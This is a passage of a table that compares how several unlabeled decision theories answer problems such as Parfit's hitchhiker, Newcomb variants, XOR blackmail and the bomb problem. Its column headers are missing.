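|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Keep the $1,000 | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Newcomb, closed box, planned before the prediction | Take both | Take one | Take one | Take one | Take one |
| Newcomb, closed box, first heard of after the prediction | Take both | Take both | Take one | Take both | Take one |
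| Transparent Newcomb, million visible, planned before the prediction | Take both | Take one | Take one | Take one | Take one |
| Transparent Newcomb, first heard of on seeing the million | Take both | Take both | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bomb visible, planned before the prediction | Pay $100 for Right | Take Left | Take Left | Pay $100 for Right | Take Left |
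| Bomb visible, planned after the prediction but before looking | Pay $100 for Right | Pay $100 for Right | Take Left | Pay $100 for Right | Take Left |
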